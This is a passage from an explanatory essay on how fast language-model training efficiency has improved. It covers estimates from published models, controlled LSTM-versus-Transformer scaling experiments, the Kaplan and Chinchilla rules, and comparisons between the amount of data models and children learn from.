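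Ho still thinks a reduction of several times a year is likely, partly because different methods point that way. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies from 2025 all use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For more direct evidence, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to medicine. Ho used other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to reach the higher score. He found a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-20b also reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI may have used a larger model to help train it.

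### When some laboratories are better than others

The 2024 formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offered the counterexample of DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, which matched two families of openly published models from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that DeepMind might have had better data, such as its much larger collection of books. Either way, the models' release dates were a poor guide to the quality of their methods and data.

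Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how such differences could distort the results. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fitted formula will attribute some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimate progress in methods. If developers with worse methods use more data to keep up, the formula will overestimate that progress. In a simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The standard analysis gave 16.5% when better methods tended to go with more data, and 93% when they tended to go with less.

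Whitfill has some evidence that the published figure is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Estimated progress in using data is inversely proportional to β, so an exponent nine times too small would make the estimated rate nine times too high. If so, the value of each token grew by only about 10% a year, rather than multiplying by about 2.5.

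Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and part of the gap may come from a difference between the formulas. The 2024 study's preferred formula sets the floor E to zero because the data did not determine its value, while the experimental formulas include a floor. Without a floor, loss appears to respond less to extra data, so the two exponents do not measure quite the same thing. The correction could be much smaller than ninefold, but the published records alone are not enough to determine its size.

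### Missing compute figures and moving tests

Large developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it. Errors in these guesses do not cancel out when a method looks for the lowest figure, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated will set a false record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold a year, until he found that a couple of database entries were wrong. The analysis may also miss models that set real records. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no reliable compute figure for it.

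Developers can also train specifically for popular benchmarks, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness. Scher's index leans towards recent tests of skills such as using software tools, which hardly anyone was training models to do in 2023. An old model may therefore look worse than its developers could have made it with the same methods. Ho thinks this problem should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because newer models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

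Post-training, the additional training that teaches a finished text predictor to follow instructions or reason through a problem, is a further gap in these estimates. Ho and colleagues excluded its effects in 2024. The later studies include some of its benefits, because it raises benchmark scores, but developers publish too little about the resources it uses for anyone to estimate a trend. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. That figure covers only training compute, but reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer.

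Another problem is that the measurements count better data as an improvement in the algorithm. Distillation adds to this problem because the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues tried to remove distilled models from their 2025 analysis. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will in practice use existing models to make new ones. His choice suits the question of how fast others can catch up, but for the original claim about hardware, it leaves out compute that was already used to train the larger models.

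### The argument over Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has access to evidence that outsiders lack. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the low cost of a strong model trained by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was roughly in line with the existing trend. He wrote that AI companies regularly find efficiency improvements, which he calls compute multipliers, and that most are small, some are twofold and a few are tenfold. He cited a 2020 estimate that algorithmic progress was 1.68-fold a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, and guessed that the rate in early 2025 was about fourfold.

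In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects that fourfold progress a year for seven years, about as long as Amodei had worked on transformers, would multiply to about 16,000-fold. Apart from the transformer itself, he can account for less than a tenfold improvement in the core algorithm since 2018. He attributes up to a factor of 3 to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and the rest to many smaller changes. He also mentions methods for handling long texts but can't estimate their value.

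Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed. It buys more chips, and delays in passing data between them reduce the figure to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. Amodei might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, even though the company has already counted the new chips at full value in its growth in compute. A new chip may also do arithmetic faster by using less precise numbers, and engineers may adapt the training program to use it. The saving could then appear under both hardware and software.

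Published figures give this argument some support. According to one of Byrnes's commenters, large training runs achieved 46% of their chips' top speed in 2022 and around 40% in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work in those years, but much of it only kept larger clusters from losing efficiency.

Several readers replied that Amodei had described the current rate, not a seven-year average. This fits his statement that progress has probably sped up a lot since 2020. Five years at 1.68-fold followed by two at fourfold would produce a total gain of about 200-fold. Byrnes considers such readings too generous, because three of the tenfold multipliers alone would produce a 1,000-fold gain.

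Amodei's guess of fourfold may include cheaper hardware, since he gives it right after saying that the 2020 figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. If it does, it is not a measure of algorithmic progress and should not be multiplied by the growth in computing power. Removing hardware improvements of about 30% a year, the rate Byrnes uses, would leave roughly threefold. That is close to the 2024 estimate, but it still includes engineering work that cannot keep compounding.

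### What falling requirements say about the claim

Even twofold progress a year would mean that early training recipes are very wasteful. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $3 million to match five years later, before any fall in chip prices. At threefold a year it would cost about $400,000, which a well-funded university laboratory might be able to afford. At tenfold it would cost $1,000, though such a rate seems unlikely to last. Karpathy's nanochat gives some reason to doubt the higher rates. Excluding savings from cheaper hardware, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could likewise account for less than 100-fold of the supposed 22,000-fold gain, so many of the savings may exist only for very large models.

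These figures support the claim about training hardware only for abilities that someone has already achieved. Amodei says that developers have put all of their savings into training better models instead of buying fewer chips, because a better model is worth so much more. The compute used to train each year's best model has therefore kept growing, even as the compute needed to match an older model has fallen.

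The records provide less evidence about learning. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes more than three-quarters of the gains to better use of compute and a minority to better use of data. The 2024 language study suggests that most of the gain came from better use of data, but Ho considers this weak evidence because small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Neither study compares a model's experience with a person's.

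The trend does not show whether progress will stop before training compute falls to the brain's level. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 10,000 times as much compute as Byrnes's estimate for a human upbringing. If those models already had human abilities, tenfold progress a year would close the gap in four years, and twofold progress would close it in thirteen. Ho and colleagues say that their results are not compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

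Records of published models contain only the methods that people have tried, so they can't show whether a different kind of algorithm exists that would need far less compute than the trend suggests. In 2016, a statistician with perfect data on every language model could have measured the rate of progress up to that point, but couldn't have worked out from those data how much compute the transformer would save a year later.

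## Controlled experiments on algorithms and scale

Records of published models can show that later models needed less compute, but not which changes were responsible. To identify those changes, researchers train models with and without a particular change and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for some of the best-known changes in language modelling to try to explain an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute most of the gain they can explain to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

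### LSTMs and Transformers

The larger change was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory), published in 1997, processes text one token at a time. It keeps a summary of the text so far as a fixed-length list of numbers, and trainable gates control what it adds and drops. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer can't process all the tokens of a passage at once. The summary also tends to lose details from much earlier in the text.

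A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier token in the passage and combine information from the most relevant ones, rather than keeping a running summary. During training, a graphics chip can do this for all the tokens in parallel, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a four-hundredth the size of GPT-2. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

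| Modern component | Alternative | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

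Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts that a modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. In a direct comparison, it needed only 7.9 times less. The experiments also included a "Retro" Transformer with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplication predicts a 3.55-times gain from modernising all four, but the measured gain was 1.33 times.

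They suggest that an old component works less well in a modern model than it did with the parts it was designed for, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. If so, removing components one by one would exaggerate what each contributed. However, the size of the shortfall depends on how they measure it. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 5.9 and 2.7. By the second measure, the four later components fall only slightly short of the prediction.

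By any of these measures, the gain at this scale is small. Even with estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total is only about 76.

### Why the gain can grow with compute

All these figures are for one small scale. Setting the old method's excess loss, A · C^(−α), equal to the new method's, B · C′^(−β), and solving for C/C′ gives the compute-equivalent gain, (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β). The gain grows with compute if β is larger than α.

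With invented exponents of α = 0.06 and β = 0.09, 1 − α/β is one third, so the gain grows with the cube root of compute. If the new method saves a factor of 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, it saves a factor of 50 at 10¹⁹ and 500 at 10²², without any change to the method.

### The scaling runs

To find the real exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web pages. They gave each model 40 tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The researchers subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

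| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the changes made since 2017 seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. Training with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW also left the exponent nearly unchanged.

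At 2017 levels of training compute, the fitted curves give the modern Transformer a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, using translation results from the paper that introduced the Transformer. In English-to-German translation, for example, the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and outperformed a combination of earlier models that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modeling, so the direction of the result does not depend on one small experiment.

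### Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised growing the model much faster than the dataset. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow roughly equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute but a quarter of the data.

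Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan rule partly to the small models used to derive it and to leaving some parameters out of the count. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the error would have wasted, assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers followed the Kaplan rule, though nobody knows how many did. The two rules do about equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the Kaplan rule takes 3.7 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule to reach the same performance, and at 10²³ FLOP it takes about 7 times as much.

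The Chinchilla correction to the Kaplan scaling rule reduced the hardware requirement but increased the learning requirement. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of about 3 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens would reach the same loss, which reduces compute by a factor of 3.7 but takes about four times as much data.

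### How the gains add up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues then extend their curves to the 2023 budget and multiply the gains:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by the Kaplan rule, and the 3.7 comes from switching to the Chinchilla rule. The 2.6 covers changes whose gains they treat as constant across scales, including a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, a figure taken from earlier studies. (Because of rounding, the three factors multiply to 3,386 rather than 3,360.) The two scale-dependent changes together give a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale (log 1,309 / log 3,360 = 0.88). At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years.

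A gain "at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP" can mean two things when the exponents differ. If the Transformer gets that budget, the published curves imply that an LSTM would need well over a thousand times as much compute to match it. This comparison reproduces the paper's figure of 1,309. If the LSTM gets that budget, a Transformer could match it with about 1/230 as much compute, and the overall total would be about 600. Both numbers are correct readings of the same curves, but the paper's formal definition of the gain corresponds to the smaller one.

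If the published-model estimate of 22,000 is right, the total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements they didn't test could explain the rest. The total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at their measured values, the total would be between 485 and 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

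### Progress compared with what?

If gains from new algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers use as the reference. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is the average growth for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so researchers using that reference would measure no progress.

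Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the published trend largely reflects this scale dependence, with researchers counting the growing benefit of one old switch as a series of new improvements. If so, forecasters can't assume that algorithms would keep improving at the historical rate if computing budgets stopped growing. But scale dependence can't explain all the recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

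### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

The largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets means extrapolating about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI made the same criticism of the paper's first version and called for larger experiments. A power law that holds for models with fewer than 30 million parameters may not hold for models with billions.

The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. In one of their tests, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout recommended in 2017 and 5.9 with no dropout. On their fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. They corrected that setting but may have missed others.

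Two of their choices could have hurt the LSTM's performance. They used a single layer and enlarged the LSTM only by making it wider, whereas they also made the Transformers deeper. Two layers performed worse in their tests at these sizes, but that is weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters. They also sent the LSTM's error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from connections across 128.

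A redesigned LSTM can match Transformers at much larger scales. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP each. Their xLSTM still carries a running summary from token to token, but its design lets a computer process many tokens in parallel during training. It reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer at every compute budget they tested. The comparison may favour xLSTM, because they took the training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model and used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention requires a lot of compute.

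This is consistent with the historical result, since nobody had xLSTM in 2017. But it suggests that models can scale well without attention, and that part of the LSTM's disadvantage came from details that people had yet to work out. The LSTM's central idea of keeping a gated summary was about twenty years old when the Transformer replaced it, and the recipe that made it competitive at this scale came even later.

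The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence that progress at small scale can be faster than these experiments suggest. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 28 of its 31-fold speed-up to a reduction in FLOP, and the remaining factor of about 1.1 to other causes. The reduction in FLOP is more than three times the 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM in the small-scale experiment. Some of the contestants' methods may work only in the contest, but a list of famous innovations probably still misses many useful small ones.

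### Later and larger tests

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit appears only at large scale. They tested several of these improvements in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
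| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They call the changes in the first three rows compute-independent, yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the decline continued, these changes would contribute very little to large models. FlashAttention speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of memory. It hardly changes the FLOP needed, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

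They classify the last two changes as compute-dependent, and both went from harmful in the smaller model to nearly neutral in the larger one. Neither clearly helped in the larger model, so the test doesn't show the large benefits their theory predicts. The sparse-attention result is also hard to interpret, because the larger model ended with a lower loss with sparse attention than without it, which by their definition should have given a gain above 1. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

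*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a change in design can produce a steeper scaling law. Its best method adds layers to a Transformer partway through training, so the early part of the run uses less compute. The researchers fitted a separate rule for each design to divide compute between model size and data, which reduces the risk of comparing a well-tuned model with a poorly tuned one.

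The growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The researchers trained the second model, which had 7.4 billion parameters, to test their extrapolation. Its compute budget was eight times the largest used in the fitting, and its result matched the predicted curve. They project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would mean the gain grows by about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model also took about 20 times less compute to match a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests, but the growth method can explain only a factor of 1.8. The remaining factor of 11 must have other causes, such as better data and other improvements since 2020.

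The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which their advantage over ordinary Transformers keeps growing with compute. The studies differ on its size, with one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the constant factor of 2 in the total of 3,360 is too low.

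### Reinforcement learning and ceilings

All the language-model experiments above measure how well a model predicts text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how this training scales in experiments that took more than 400,000 processor-hours. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

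R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Training recipes differ in their ceilings, the success rates they approach as compute grows. In an early version of one recipe, doing the last step of the model's arithmetic more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. By that fit, the less precise version would never reach a success rate of 0.55 on any compute budget. The compute-equivalent gain for that target therefore has no finite value, and more hardware can't substitute for the better software.

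Components interacted here too. Removing the precise arithmetic from the finished recipe barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, although a larger model did benefit from it. Some choices had opposite effects early and late in training. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised its ceiling. A run of the best recipe extended to 100,000 processor-hours closely matched a prediction made from its first half.

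These results show that some reinforcement-learning methods help only with enough compute, but they don't give a gain that can be compared with 3,360. The ceilings are estimated from curves fitted to results on problems similar to those used in training. The size of the starting model also matters. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, though this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model beforehand. Forethought adds that a model must sometimes succeed before rewards can teach it anything, so reinforcement learning may hardly work below a certain scale, but it considers the evidence inconclusive.

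### Small budgets and high targets

The Transformer is the best-known software advance in language modelling, but its full benefit appeared only when developers spent far more on training. This counts against the idea that the right software makes large machines unnecessary. Developers with the largest budgets gained the most from the Transformer, so they had another reason to buy more hardware.

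But the steeper scaling law also reduces the compute needed to reach any given high level of performance. To match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly seven times what Google used for PaLM. The fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a 2022 gaming graphics card could perform in a fraction of a second. If the curves hold at that scale, the Transformer needs less compute in any training run of practical interest.

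The gain is small only at budgets that are very small by present standards. The same card could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about two minutes. In two weeks it could perform about 10²⁰, and at that budget the extrapolated curves imply a total gain of around 700, a fifth of the gain at the 2023 budget. An ordinary laboratory can therefore get much of the benefit, though a company with a data centre gets more.

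Even with the modern Transformer, which has the steeper curve, halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute, compared with about 31,000 times for the LSTM.

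## How much data and experience learning needs

The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers trained every model on the same text, so they could not show how much developers have gained by choosing better text. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and his co-author Han published an experiment that varied both the model recipe and the text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open language model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, consists of pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consists of pages that a trained filter picked from scrapes of the whole web.

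Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and datasets on budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and worked out how much compute the old and new versions needed to reach the same score. They could not compare them by loss, because a model does best on text that resembles its own training data. At the largest budget, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

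They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each, with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and another for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores, so a good dataset seems to help an old recipe about as much as a new one. The gains overlap more when measured in compute. Multiplying the separate savings from recipes and datasets gives 44-fold, but switching from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 pair cut the compute needed by only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

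Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can absorb nearly everything, and a strict filter may leave so little text that a large model has to reread it dozens of times. Their largest training run used about a thousandth of the compute of a notable 2023 model. Many of the newer recipes' features keep huge training runs from failing or reduce the computation that long texts require, so they do little for small runs. Tuning was also unequal, because OLMo-2's developers had published good learning rates for small models, while Patel and Han had to estimate them for the other recipes from a limited search. The series starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch to the Transformer.

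Which training data is better depends heavily on the test. Although the Pile is a newer collection than OpenWebText, models trained on it did worse, probably because it includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, which help little with easy questions in everyday English.

### Paying for better text

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had proposed a similar experiment a year earlier. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argued that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly came from data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which does far better on tests than Meta's Llama 2 even though their designs and training setups are nearly identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 learned from more text, including large amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the test material.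 Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover.

He says he has no detailed evidence and relies on experience. The experiment by Patel and Han supports his view for small models and public datasets, but it did not include synthetic data or examples written by experts, which he considers the most important recent changes.

If he is right, developers who know the algorithm must still buy a lot of training material. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training examples, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI developers. The two companies pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. Developers also commission copies of popular websites for models to practise on. Some of the saving in compute has therefore come from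 using more human labour.

Other experiments get more out of text that developers already have. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay arguing that the difference between people and machines is smaller than it looks, describes several. Repeating text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training collection, then trained on both the original and new documents. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

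Before training a model on any human text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. Some of what a model normally learns from text must therefore be a general skill of spotting rules, which it can also learn from patterns that are easy to generate by computer.

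### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, according to research cited in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That comes to less than 100 million by age 13. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the gap "close to a million fold difference".

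A millionfold difference requires 200 trillion tokens, which is in the upper part of Patel's range. The open models listed in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* used about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. But 2,000 words per waking hour is nearly 12 million a year, well above the range Warstadt and colleagues give. Using a lower figure for the child could double the ratio.

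The ratio also compares how much people and models read, which is not quite the same as how much they need to read. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, most programming languages and the contents of many textbooks. Nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what one adult knows.

Single skills allow a closer comparison. Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes part of this gap to the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion heavily compressed parameters. That is thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain, and smaller models generally need more data.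 The essay also recalculates AlphaStar's practice from the speed of its training system and gets about 13,300 years of play instead of 60,000, which is still far more than any person could play.

Byrnes replied in the comments that a small computer can't be the whole explanation, because nobody has a general learning program, even one running in a data centre, that could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essayist agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Until someone runs that experiment, it is unclear whether the shortfall comes from size or software.

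### Whether evolution counts

People often object that evolution has already trained humans for hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store what that training produced. Only 1% or 2% of its 750 megabytes code for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could have passed on a good learning rule and good learning goals, but people have to get the knowledge itself from experience during their lifetimes.

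People start new tasks with useful assumptions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise ladders, keys or monsters. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program, because it had started with no information about what the objects were. The experiment does not show which assumptions the players had inherited and which they had learned as children.

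The information evolution put in the genome is less of a problem than it seems for the claim that learning follows easily once the software is known. That information is part of the software, and someone who knew it could copy it into every new machine with almost no effort. The long search that produced it counts as part of finding the software. A complete description of the software would include this information, but someone with only the central idea might have to repeat some of the search.

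### Whether sight and touch count

Children also see, hear and touch things, and how much data this adds depends on the unit used to measure it. Patel says in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens in present models. A person is awake for roughly 100,000 hours before turning 18, or about 100 billion tokens at that rate. Frontier models would then use a few hundred times as much data as a person, instead of 100,000 times.

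Children take in more data than large language models when the data is counted in bits. LeCun estimated in 2024 that the optic nerves of a four-year-old had carried over 50 times as much data as a large model's training text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects this estimate with measurements from guinea-pig retinas, which suggest that each nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second instead of 80. The corrected total by age 12 is still about 300 terabytes, compared with roughly 80 for the largest open text collections. Much of the visual data is redundant, because one moment usually looks almost the same as the next.

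Patel and Byrnes point out that people born blind are as intelligent as everyone else, although sight supplies most of the bits people take in through their senses. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. This is good evidence that people don't need most of the visual data. It doesn't show how much they learn from acting on the world and seeing, hearing or feeling the result, which may teach them a lot per bit.

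### How far a bigger model would help

Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain its efficiency. The Chinchilla scaling law lets us estimate the effect. It gives the loss as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. When a developer divides compute in the best way, the second term is β/α times the third. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The amount of data could therefore fall by a factor of

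(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The calculation assumes a model trained on the optimal amount of text for its size. Developers usually train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run, and Patel and Han say that the ratio of text to parameters can be up to 100 times higher than optimal. For such a model, the same formula implies that data could be cut about 200-fold. That would close much more of the gap than Patel allows, though it still falls far short of 100,000-fold. The formula may also fail for models hundreds of times larger than any used to fit it.

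### Training on a hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much less data language models need when their software improves. In the first contest, which Warstadt and colleagues describe, research groups trained language models on at most 100 million words, more than half of them from speech. The best entries used LTG-BERT, a Transformer adapted for small datasets. On the contest's tests, they beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly cover grammar and language understanding, and the models received extra training for some of them, so a good score does not show that a model can talk like a 12-year-old.

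Many groups tried to imitate a child's education by training models on simple text before harder text, usually with little success. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new designs and new training objectives worked best in that contest. The winners included a mixture-of-experts model and a model that learned by restoring corrupted text. These results support the view that better software reduces the learning requirement.

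Some of the reduction comes from using more compute. In 2024 the organisers found that models improved when they reread the text more often. This favoured groups with more computers, so the organisers set a limit of about ten readings. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules still don't limit the number of FLOP, so a group may do as much arithmetic as it likes on each word.

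Pictures and teachers have helped language models less than comparisons with children would suggest. Entrants in one track of the BabyLM competition could train on captioned images, and those in another could have a larger model correct their model's writing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry with images beat the organisers' own baseline models, and no entry with a teacher beat the best models trained on text alone. Children may get more from pictures and corrections because they have a better way of learning from them.

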